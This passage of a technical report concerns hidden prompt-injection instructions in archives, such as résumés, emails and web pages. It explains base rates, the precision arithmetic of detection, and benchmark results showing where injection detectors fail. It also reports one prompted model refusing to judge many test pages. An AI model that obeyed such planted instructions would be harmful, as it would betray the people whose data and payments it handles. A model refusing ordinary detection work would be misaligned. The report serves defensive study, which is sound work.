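Differences in definition and method explain part of the spread in rates, as the gap between 814 suspicious skills and 21 confirmed ones shows, but they can't explain all of it. If only one in ten of the flagged résumés contained a real instruction to a model, the rate would still be about 1,000 per million, more than a hundred times the web's.

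The main reason is probably motive. People plant instructions where they expect a model to read the text and where they gain something if it obeys. Job applicants stand to gain, and they can expect a model to read their résumés, since 82% of companies used AI to review them, according to a survey that Entrepreneur cites. On Moltbook the intended readers are all agents, and an agent that installs a skill is supposed to follow it. Someone writing an ordinary web page has no particular model in mind and usually nothing to gain. Consistent with this explanation, Khodayari and colleagues found raised rates on job and shopping sites, even among some of the most popular ones, and comparatively low rates on banking and air travel sites.

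How common hidden instructions are also depends on how easy it is to submit text in bulk. One person can upload hundreds of skills or post thousands of messages in an afternoon, but an applicant normally sends an employer one résumé. Researchers tend to study archives where they have already heard of problems, so the published rates probably overrepresent the worst archives.

### Why the web's rate does not carry over to a private archive

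A small part of a private archive can supply nearly all the finds. The archive's overall rate is the average of each part's rate, weighted by that part's share of the items. Suppose a company stores one million items, of which 10,000 are résumés. If 0.9% of the résumés contain hidden text that counts as a find, they contribute 90 finds. If everything else matches the web's rate of 8 per million, the other 990,000 items contribute about 8. The archive then has about 98 finds per million, roughly twelve times the web's rate, and 92% of them are in résumés.

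Old emails lower an archive's rate of hidden instructions. Murray traces the first known hidden prompt to March 2023, when a researcher put white text on his own web page to mislead Microsoft's Bing. An email from 2015 can't contain an instruction written for a language model, so if four fifths of a mailbox predates 2023, the rate for the whole mailbox is about a fifth of the rate for its recent mail. This doesn't apply to old web pages, because an owner may have added an instruction last year, and Common Crawl records the page as it stands on the day of the crawl.

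Stored copies can also contain instructions that are no longer on the live web. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the pages' HTML, whether in visible parts or concealed, had disappeared in roughly three months. An organisation that saved those pages in October would still have the missing instructions.

A single sender can change the rate of hidden instructions in an archive. In a company with 5,000 employees and 50 million stored emails, one malicious message sent to everybody adds 100 copies per million emails. Those copies are all part of one attack, so a scan should report the number of distinct messages and senders as well as the number of items.

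In the most extreme case, the organisers of ICML 2026 put hidden prompts into every submitted paper to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers linked to them had broken those rules. A reviewer who saved the assigned papers has a folder in which nearly every file contains an instruction to a model.

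### Prevalences to plan with

A sensible planning range for a general archive of mail and documents is 1 to 100 hidden instructions per million items, with 10 as the middle case. I judged this range by analogy with the public figures. The low end is close to the web's rate for promotion, data theft and destructive commands, and it suits an archive that is mostly old or internal. The middle is close to the web's overall rate. The high end allows for a modest number of job applications or one mass mailing. It would also cover the web's actual rate if phrase search had found only one instruction in twelve.

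Job applications and other collections whose authors expect an AI model to judge their work need a separate estimate of about 10,000 per million.

| Prevalence per million | Where it might apply | Hidden instructions in 10 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly old or internal material | 10 |
| 10 | Recent mail and documents, many from outsiders | 100 |
| 100 | The same, with some job applications or a mass mailing | 1,000 |
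| 10,000 | Job applications alone | 100,000 |

An organisation can narrow the range before scanning by counting how many of its items date from after 2022, how many came from outside and how many were job applications. It should scan the job applications separately, because a combined rate would be wrong for both groups.

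## Working out how many alarms will be false

In an archive where hidden instructions are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms are false, even if it wrongly flags only one harmless document in a thousand. Anyone planning a scan can calculate what share of the alarms will be false from the prevalence p, the recall R and the false-positive rate F.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose someone picks a document at random from the archive. The chance that it contains a hidden instruction and that the detector catches it is p × R. The chance that it is harmless and that the detector flags it anyway is (1 − p) × F. Every alarm is one or the other, so the share of alarms that are true is:

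precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F)

Take an archive of 100 million documents with 8 hidden instructions per million, the rate that phrase search found on the public web. It contains 800 hidden instructions. A detector with a recall of 80% finds 640 of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 99,999,200 documents:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | True finds | Precision | Alarms to read per true find |
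|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 640 | 0.06% | 1,560 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 640 | 0.6% | 157 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 640 | 6% | 17 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 640 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 0.00064% | 640 | 640 | 50% | 2 |

At one minute per alarm, one person working full time would need about nine years to check the alarms in the first row and less than a week to check those in the fourth.

If a share p of the texts contain hidden instructions, half the alarms are true when p times the recall R equals (1 − p) times the false-positive rate F. Since 1 − p is almost 1, this happens when F is about p × R, which here is 6.4 in a million. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raising recall from 80% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.64% to 0.79%, while halving the false-positive rate instead doubles precision to nearly 1.3%.

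A false alarm rate of a few in a million is attainable, at least for a crude detector. The phrase search of 1.2 billion web pages matched about 10,700 pages that had no real instruction, or 9 in a million, but nobody knows what share of the pages with real instructions it found.

The share of alarms that are false depends as much on how common hidden instructions are as on the detector. If a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is 0.08% in an archive where one document in a million contains a hidden instruction. In a collection of job applications where 10,000 in a million do, its precision is 89%.

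Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the size of this effect with a very different detector, which looks for economic announcements in the price record of a stock-index future. Official calendars show which of its detections are real. On the US Federal Reserve's meeting dates, every candidate was a real announcement and precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of candidates were real and precision was 91%. On a run of ordinary business days, 10.5% were real and precision fell to 18.3%. For those ordinary days, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%, whereas averaging the first two results would have given 95.5%.

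The Federal Reserve test also shows why a test made up only of attacks is no use for planning a scan. Precision in such a test is 100% whatever the false-positive rate, because there is no harmless text to flag.

### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduced this argument to computer security. Intrusion detection systems search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. People tend to guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

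Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records show signs of intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of the alarms are true if the detector catches all 20 records, and 58% if it catches 70% of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are true. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. When he compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close.

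His figures for intrusions were assumptions, but later measurements suggest the same conclusion. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how detection rules change over time, cites work by Yang and colleagues at a real security operations centre, where staff received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts came from true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% came from failed attempts. In 49%, the rule correctly matched the activity it described, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. More accurate matching would not remove those alerts, just as it would not stop a phrase search from flagging a tutorial that quotes an attack.

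Axelsson also took studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm that is false half the time. That standard is too strict for an archive scan, because a reviewer working through a list expects most entries to be harmless and, unlike an operator, doesn't have to drop other work for each alarm. Still, a reviewer who has just dismissed 150 harmless documents may well dismiss the next one too, even if it contains hidden instructions.

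### Why common test scores hide the problem

Researchers usually test detectors on collections with a far higher share of attacks than any archive. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked agents in records of the agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the records in test sets that also contained normal ones, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

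Accuracy, the share of items a detector classifies correctly, is the most misleading score. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless documents, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an accuracy of 89.5%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.001% raises accuracy only to 90.0%, even though it cuts the false alarms in the worked archive from a million to a thousand. Accuracy measured on the archive itself would be even more misleading, because a detector that never flags anything would be right about 99.9992% of the documents.

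The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. Neither quantity depends on prevalence, so the curve is the same whether attacks are half of all documents or one in 125,000. The part of the curve that matters when attacks are rare is also too small to see. On a chart ten centimetres wide, a false-positive rate of 1% is one millimetre from the left edge. The rate required for the archive in the worked example, 6.4 in a million, is less than a thousandth of a millimetre from the edge.

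Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item. A perfect detector has an area of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The part of the curve with false-positive rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area. Two detectors can therefore have nearly identical areas even if only one is useful for a scan.

One of the prompt-injection detectors in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) had an area under the curve of 0.998 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.98. Its precision was 7% when Shire and Kim recalculated it for one attack in every 1,000 items. With the same error rates and 8 attacks per million items, about one alarm in 1,700 would be true.

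Language models used as detectors have the same problem. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) asked models to judge whether other models' answers contained covert manipulation. For one kind of manipulation, GPT-4.1 had 99% recall and 82% precision when half the answers were manipulative. If only 5% were manipulative, the same error rates would give a precision of about 19%.

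Unlike a ROC curve, a precision-recall curve shows how precision falls as negatives become more common. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative items, then increased the negatives to 10,000. The ROC curves did not change. But at the threshold where one classifier caught half the positives, its false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600 and its precision fell from about 75% to 25%.

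The choice of curve can also change which detector looks best. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared tools that search a genome for a rare type of gene, with 111 real examples among about 13,500 candidates. The tool with the largest area under the ROC curve (0.886) had an area of only 0.054 under the precision-recall curve. Another tool had a smaller ROC area (0.772) but twice the precision-recall area.

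A precision-recall curve from a test set that is half attacks shows the precision only for that test set. The curve has to be redrawn for the archive by putting the recall and false-positive rate at each threshold into the formula, along with the archive's prevalence of attacks.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common advice to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve whenever positives are rare. They prove that this area rises most when a detector fixes mistakes among its highest-scoring items, while the ROC area rises equally for every fix. The precision-recall area therefore suits a team that can read only the top of a list. It is less suitable for cleaning an archive, where low-scoring attacks are the ones that get through.

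They also show that the precision-recall area can favour groups with higher prevalence. In an archive that mixes job applications with ordinary mail, choosing a detector by this measure could therefore mean picking the one that is best on job applications and poor on everything else. Whoever runs a scan can avoid the dispute by comparing detectors separately on each part of the archive, at the threshold they would use.

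### Long documents multiply the errors

Many detectors can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a scan splits long documents into chunks and flags a document if any chunk looks suspicious. Each chunk is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability f, and errors on different chunks are independent, it wrongly flags a document of n chunks with probability:

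1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per chunk, a document with 20 chunks has a 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, chance of being falsely flagged. If every document in the example archive had 20 chunks, the scan would produce nearly 2 million false alarms instead of 100,000. To keep the rate per document at 6.4 in a million, the rate per chunk would have to be about 0.3 in a million.

Errors within a document are not independent, because a security manual, for example, may trigger the detector on page after page. At the extreme, if the detector flags either every chunk of a harmless document or none, the false alarm rate per document stays at 0.1%. The true rate is between 0.1% and 2%, and a team can find it only by testing whole documents. Tests on single prompts or short passages will usually show a lower false alarm rate than the team will see when scanning the archive.

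Requiring two suspicious chunks before flagging a document would cut the 2% false alarm rate to about 0.02% if errors were independent. But it would miss any instruction that fits in one chunk, as most probably do. It could still catch attacks like the EchoLeak email, which repeated its instructions under many headings.

### Showing that the rate is low enough

A detector that flags none of 1,000 harmless documents might still have a false-positive rate far too high for an archive. By the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and credits the formula to Hanley.

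If the false-positive rate is F, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless documents is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nF). This chance falls to 5% when nF is about 3, so an F larger than about 3/n would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time.

To show that F is below 6 in a million, a team therefore needs to scan 3 ÷ 0.000006, or 500,000, harmless documents without a single false alarm. Even a detector whose F is actually 1 in a million has about a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm in that many documents, and the team would then need a larger sample to make the same claim. The documents must also be varied, since half a million copies of a few newsletters would prove very little.

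Published tests are far smaller. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, one detector caught 76% of the attacks and flagged none of 825 harmless records. They calculated that its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. If it were, and 8 in every million records were attacks, fewer than one alarm in 600 would be true.

The test takes much less labour than its size suggests. A random sample of 500,000 documents from the example archive contains only about four hidden instructions, so nearly all of it is harmless. The team runs the detector on the sample and reads only what it flags, which is enough to count false alarms but not to measure recall. Nobody has to label the rest, because an unflagged document can't be a false alarm.

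The upper limit is a poor number to plan with, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper limits as a precaution can backfire when further decisions depend on them. Suppose a detector has raised no false alarms on 10,000 documents. The upper limit on its false alarm rate is 300 in a million, which implies a precision of about 2% in the worked archive, and a manager might cancel the scan. If the true rate is 1 in a million, precision would be 86%. It is better to plan with a best estimate based on everything known about the detector, and to check how the decision changes across the plausible range of rates.

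### The mix of harmless documents

The formula treats F as one number, but a detector makes more mistakes on some harmless documents than on others. Abbasi and colleagues measured how much this matters on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic records of agents using tools such as email and banking software. One of their detectors flagged 77% of the attacked records, 11.8% of the ordinary harmless ones and 38.7% of the hard negatives. They kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the harmless records:

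| Harmless records in the test | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 3.9% |

Precision varied threefold even though the detector, threshold and prevalence stayed the same. The data were records of agents' actions, not stored text, but the same arithmetic applies to documents, and the gap between easy and hard cases can be wider. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 31% of harmless prompts on security-related topics.

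Hard negatives, harmless documents that resemble attacks, can cause most of the false alarms even when they are rare. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.001% on ordinary documents but flags 30% of harmless documents that discuss prompt injection. If 10,000 documents in an archive of 100 million discuss it, they produce 3,000 false alarms, three times as many as the rest of the archive. Precision falls from 39% to 14%. A software company's archive will probably contain more such documents than a bakery's, so neither company should rely on a false-positive rate measured on the other's archive.

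### When an alarm is worth reading

Low precision doesn't by itself make a scan a waste of money. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for intrusion alarms: the article notes that acting on all of them is costly when most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The way out is to compare costs. It is worth reviewing an alarm when:

precision × harm avoided per true find > cost of the review

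The harm avoided is the expected loss if the instruction stayed in the archive. It depends on how likely an agent is to read the document and obey the instruction, and on how much damage would follow. The lowest acceptable precision is the cost of a review divided by the harm avoided.

In an invented example, an organisation runs the same detector on two archives. One is a general document store that its agents rarely open. The other is the finance department's mail, which is read by an agent that can make payments. In both, 8 documents per million contain a hidden instruction, and the detector has 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. A successful attack would cost $100,000, and reviewing a flagged document costs $2. In the general store, an agent has a 5% chance of reading a given document and a 1% chance of obeying an instruction in it, so removing one instruction avoids an expected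 loss of $50. In the finance mail, the agent reads everything and has a 5% chance of obeying, so removing one avoids an expected loss of $5,000.

| | General store | Finance mail |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 million | 1 million |
| Alarms | 100,640 | about 1,006 |
| Precision | 0.64% | 0.64% |
| Expected benefit per alarm | $0.32 | $32 |
| Cost of reviewing all alarms | $201,000 | $2,000 |
| Harm avoided | $32,000 | $32,000 |
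| Lowest precision worth tolerating | 4% | 0.04% |

Reviewing the alarms from the general store would cost six times as much as it saved, and would be worthwhile only if the false-positive rate were about 0.015% or lower. Reviewing the alarms from the finance mail would save sixteen times what it cost, even though 156 of every 157 are false, and would still be worthwhile at a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

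*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on testing defences against deepfake scams, makes the same point about phone calls. More false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a call back before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. The paper also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, which can raise both the stakes and the share of checked cases that are scams. For an archive, that means first scanning material that outsiders can write to and a powerful agent will read.

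The rule applies to each alarm, so average precision can be misleading. High-scoring alarms are usually more likely to be true than those just above the threshold. A team can sort its alarms by score, review a sample from each range and stop where the expected benefit no longer justifies the review. Even in the general store, the highest-scoring alarms might be worth reading.

The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every real instruction they see. If boredom makes them miss half, the finance review prevents only $16,000 of harm. That is still a good return on $2,000, but three hidden instructions that the detector found would remain in the mail.

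## How well current detectors perform

Published tests of detectors rarely measure false-positive rates below one in a thousand. For half the alarms in the example archive to be true, the rate would have to be less than a hundredth of that. The tests also give conflicting results about which detectors are good, since a detector that catches nearly every attack in one test can miss nearly every attack in another.

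### How the main kinds of detector work

The simplest detectors search for phrases that attackers commonly use. More refined ones give each kind of phrase a weight and add up the weights. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes a detector that adds 3.6 points for an attempt to override earlier instructions, 2.8 for a request to encode or disguise text, and another 2.0 if both appear. A prompt that tells a model to ignore its instructions and then encode a secret word scores 8.4. Other rules subtract points, for instance when a text discusses prompt injection without attempting it.

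A keyword detector lets reviewers see exactly which rules a text triggered, but it misses attacks that use none of its listed words. One that Shire and Kim wrote as a baseline caught 3.5% of the attacks in their main test and flagged 22.9% of a set of harmless prompts about security and similar topics.

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model already trained on a large body of text. Its developers train it further on thousands of examples labelled "attack" or "harmless" so that it can give new text a score between 0 and 1. Most have fewer than 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so they are far smaller and cheaper to run than a chatbot. Many can read only 512 tokens at once. The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups, which may be a topic or writing style instead of whether the text contains an instruction.

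The remaining option is to prompt a general-purpose language model. It receives a written policy along with the text and answers whether the text contains an injection. This requires no training, and the policy can include a team's own rule for what to flag. But most such detectors answer only yes or no, so a team has no threshold to raise when they flag too much. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) avoids this by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer.

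A less direct method is to ask a model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the text under examination. If the model doesn't repeat the string, it has presumably obeyed the text instead. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 991 attack texts aimed at web agents, and it caught none.

### PromptShield and the first tests at low false-positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues argued in *PromptShield* (January 2025) that a detector has to be judged at very low false-positive rates. They fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 20,000 examples and tested it on about 24,000 others. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 65.3% of the attacks, while the best earlier detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, caught 9.4%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Prompt Guard caught 12.8% in this test, compared with the 71% Meta had reported.

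The PromptShield detector caught far fewer attacks as the limit on false alarms became stricter. It caught 94.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, 87.8% at 0.5%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. Smaller models with the same training did much worse. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one with 184 million parameters caught 31.5% of attacks and one with 61 million caught 3.1%. The 184-million-parameter model could reach 0.05% only by flagging nothing, because some harmless items had the highest scores in the test.

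Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 examples raised recall from 60.1% to 65.3% at a 0.1% false positive rate, but at the stricter 0.05% rate, recall fell from 50.7% to 47.5%.

These results are probably better than the detector would achieve on an archive. Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data itself, which they acknowledge was a mistake, since someone scanning real text doesn't know in advance which items are attacks. Most of the attacks came from a few templates that add a new task to an ordinary request. The training and test attacks used different wording but largely the same templates. The harmless items were chatbot questions and task prompts, with no old emails among them. The strictest result depends on at most 12 harmless items, which is 0.05% of 24,000.

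### Why a good score on one test may not carry over

Liu tested fifteen detectors in October 2026 on three sets of attacks. BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo simulates an assistant for office work, travel and banking, and plants attacks in the data its tools return. The third set uses τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu added attacks to the product names in the shop's database. For each set, Liu chose the threshold at which a detector wrongly flagged 1% of that set's harmless items, and measured what share of the attacks it caught. The table gives five of the detectors, along with a prompted model that Liu tested for comparison:

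| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, the rankings on those two sets had a Kendall's τ of 0.01, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Even the rankings on the two sets that simulate agents had a τ of 0.28. Akinrele and Gowda also found that no detector came first in every setting they tried.

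BIPIA is probably the most relevant of the three sets for someone scanning old mail because it includes emails, while the other two are mostly structured records. The results on BIPIA are discouraging because only PIGuard, which had an advantage, caught more than 60% of the attacks.

PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 texts from BIPIA, including 31% of its harmless emails and 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half set aside for training. Liu measured the 95.1% using only attacks from the other half, none of which appear in PIGuard's training data, so PIGuard had not memorised them. But both halves came from the same process, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of text, so the score shows how well PIGuard handles material like its training data. A 2025 comparison of nine detectors by Mozilla.ai had recommended PIGuard based on its results on BIPIA's emails and tables.

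A detector can miss an attack it was trained on when that attack appears in a different kind of text. Liu took the τ-bench attacks from a collection of 62, of which 53 were in PIGuard's training data as short prompts. When Liu put the attacks into product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. Horizon-Labs performed best on both agent sets, although Liu's search for exact copies found none of their attacks in its training data. Some of that data consisted of documents and tool responses with planted instructions, so it resembled the test in form. A team scanning old mail should therefore look for a detector trained on emails with planted instructions, and test it on attacks from a different source.

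### False alarms on ordinary text

Liu also ran the detectors on 7,504 harmless passages of 80 to 220 words. About a third came from business emails, a third from educational web pages and a third from READMEs, the files that introduce software projects. At their default thresholds, the detectors wrongly flagged from 0.1% of the passages (the larger Prompt Guard 2) to 99.9% (an older classifier called JasperLS). Liu left out two other detectors that flagged every README passage. One of them also flagged some sentences as plain as a remark about nice weather.

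A detector's false-positive rate can vary widely between kinds of harmless text. ProtectAI v2, a widely used classifier, flagged 0.5% of the web pages, 1.2% of the emails, 9.8% of the READMEs and 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a record containing only a notice that a password had been updated. A detector could therefore raise far more false alarms on an archive with many receipts, logs and database exports than a test on prose would suggest.

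Formatting causes some of these errors. Many of the READMEs that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu removed the markup, the share PIGuard flagged fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Removing field names from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about 73% of the attacks. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 3.0% of them, even with the field names removed.

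Cleaning up formatting before a scan takes little work and is worth doing, as long as the software keeps any text inside comments and hidden elements. If it deletes that text along with the tags, it may remove the attack from the scanner's copy but leave it in the archive.

Liu did not measure how many attacks the detectors catch when the threshold is set on ordinary emails and web pages. The 0.1% for Prompt Guard 2 on ordinary text and the 69.4% recall on AgentDojo were measured at different thresholds and on different material, so they can't be combined into one estimate.

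### Attacks found on live websites

Most tests use attacks that researchers invented. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected most of their attacks from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection word for word and rewrote the sensitive parts of the page around it to protect privacy. They also made a copy of each page without the injection. Because the two versions are otherwise the same, a detector can't score well by relying on a page's topic or style.

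The test set has 9,175 such pairs, each in several formats. HTML is the page's source code, and Markdown is nearly plain text with a few formatting marks. Chen and colleagues also trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 other pairs. The recall figures below follow from the accuracy and F1 scores they report:

| Detector | False-positive rate, HTML | Recall, HTML | False-positive rate, Markdown | Recall, Markdown |
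|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | 98% | 7.40% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 4.03% | about 80% | 3.77% | about 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 14.32% | 97% | 15.10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 20.99% | 98% | 21.21% | 97% |

BrowseSafe-Guard beat the prompted models on HTML by a wide margin, though it is much smaller. Chen and colleagues made its training pages by the same process as the test pages, which gave it the same kind of advantage that PIGuard had on BIPIA. The prompted models had only a written policy. On a company's old mail, the gap could shrink or reverse.

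BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged more than five times as many pages in Markdown as in HTML, and agents often receive text that resembles Markdown. A stricter threshold cut the false positive rate on Markdown to 0.88% but also lowered recall to about 84%. Switching from HTML to Markdown reduced recall by only 4 points for attacks that openly tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for some subtler kinds, such as text that tries to change the agent's preferences.

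Prompted models can also refuse to judge the text. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to judge 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. It wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean pages it did judge, or 23.6% of all clean pages if each refusal counts as an alarm. A scan that uses such a model needs another way to handle the refused items.

BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor, while the leading commercial models cost between $19 and $181. Scanning 100 million pages would cost about $18,000 with BrowseSafe-Guard and $1.9 million to $18 million with the commercial models. BrowseSafe-Guard takes about 0.2 seconds per HTML page, so one processor would need roughly eight months to scan them all, and a hundred could finish in under three days. Its false-alarm rate on HTML implies 1.35 million false alarms, which would cost $2.7 million to review at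 $2 each, far more than the scan itself.

### What collecting the pages revealed

Chen and colleagues started from real browsing, so the way they collected pages is itself evidence of how detectors perform. A classifier built into the browser agent flagged about 603,000 pages. They also added pages that matched any of 25 search patterns, up to 3,000 a day, and had 1,092,957 pages after removing duplicates. Three language models then judged each page twice. The researchers kept a page if at least four of the six answers said it contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, so at least two models had to agree. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, met that standard.

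By this standard, about 19 of every 20 preselected pages were false alarms. This figure combines results from the classifier and the search patterns, and the two may have performed differently. Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, its precision would have been only about 10%.

The vote is a weaker check than careful human review. GPT-5.5, one of the voters, wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless pages in the later test, so some of the 58,036 may be harmless. The count also doesn't measure prevalence, because Chen and colleagues did not publish how many pages the agent read.

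An attack entered the collection only if a classifier or search pattern flagged it and a majority vote then confirmed it. The collection therefore lacks attacks that all existing detectors miss, so the recall figures are probably too high for the full range of attacks on the web. The false-positive rates may also be too high, because the clean pages are copies of pages that were flagged, and a random page from an archive might be easier to recognise as harmless.

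### Harmless text about security

Shire and Kim's best detector misclassified 31% of the security-related prompts they took from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, which people had written for other purposes. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts to resemble attacks, and the detector flagged 48% of them.

Raising the threshold would not remove most of these errors. In one training run, the detector scored 32% of all the harmless security prompts above 0.9, where real attacks also score, so no threshold could reliably separate them from attacks. Wording also had a strong effect. Among the prompts from public collections, the detector flagged 59% of those with phrases such as "act as" or "imagine you are", and 25% of the rest.

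Shire and Kim then added to the training data 419 harmless examples that resemble attacks. The error rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. The extra examples resembled only their own prompts. Shire and Kim did not test whether extra examples from the public collections would work better, but a team could try a similar approach by adding real security newsletters and internal warnings from its own archive to the training data.

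The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are true, falls as attacks become rarer. It is 89.3% when 10% of prompts are attacks, 43.1% when 1% are, and 7% when one in 1,000 is.

### Attacks that contain no explicit order

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues divided their 991 attack texts by whether two people agreed that a text contained an explicit instruction. The best single detector was GPT-4o, prompted to judge whether a text contains malicious instructions. It caught 96% of one kind of explicit attack and 61% of another, but none of the 390 texts without an explicit instruction. Some of those texts may fall outside the definition of a hidden instruction, because they mislead a model without telling it to do anything. But the detector also caught fewer than 1% of pop-up window attacks, all of which contain instructions. Liu and colleagues think the surrounding text in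 the pop-ups obscures the instructions.

Overall, this detector caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.11% of the harmless texts, or 3 out of 2,707. Several detectors used together caught slightly more attacks but wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless comments. Liu and colleagues estimate that this rate would cause a false alarm on 15.5% of web pages, since a typical page in their data has between six and seven comments.

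### The same rates in an archive of 100 million documents

The table applies the main results to the archive used earlier, which has 100 million documents and 800 hidden instructions. This assumes that each detector would perform as well there as in its test and make one decision per document.

| Detector and test | False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms | True finds | Alarms to read per true find |
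|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Jacob and colleagues) | 0.1% | 65.3% | 100,000 | 522 | 190 |
| Prompt Guard, same test | 0.1% | 9.4% | 100,000 | 75 | 1,300 |
| GPT-4o, prompted (Liu and colleagues) | 0.11% | 28% | 110,000 | 220 | 500 |
| PIGuard on BIPIA (Liu) | 1% | 95.1% | 1 million | 761 | 1,300 |
| PIGuard on AgentDojo (Liu) | 1% | 2.1% | 1 million | 17 | 60,000 |
| Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo (Liu) | 1% | 82.2% | 1 million | 658 | 1,500 |
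| Best detector, ordinary prompts (Shire and Kim) | 1.3% | 99% | 1.3 million | 790 | 1,700 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML (Chen and colleagues) | 1.35% | 98% | 1.35 million | 780 | 1,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML (Chen and colleagues) | 4.03% | 80% | 4 million | 640 | 6,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML (Chen and colleagues) | 14.32% | 97% | 14.3 million | 770 | 18,500 |

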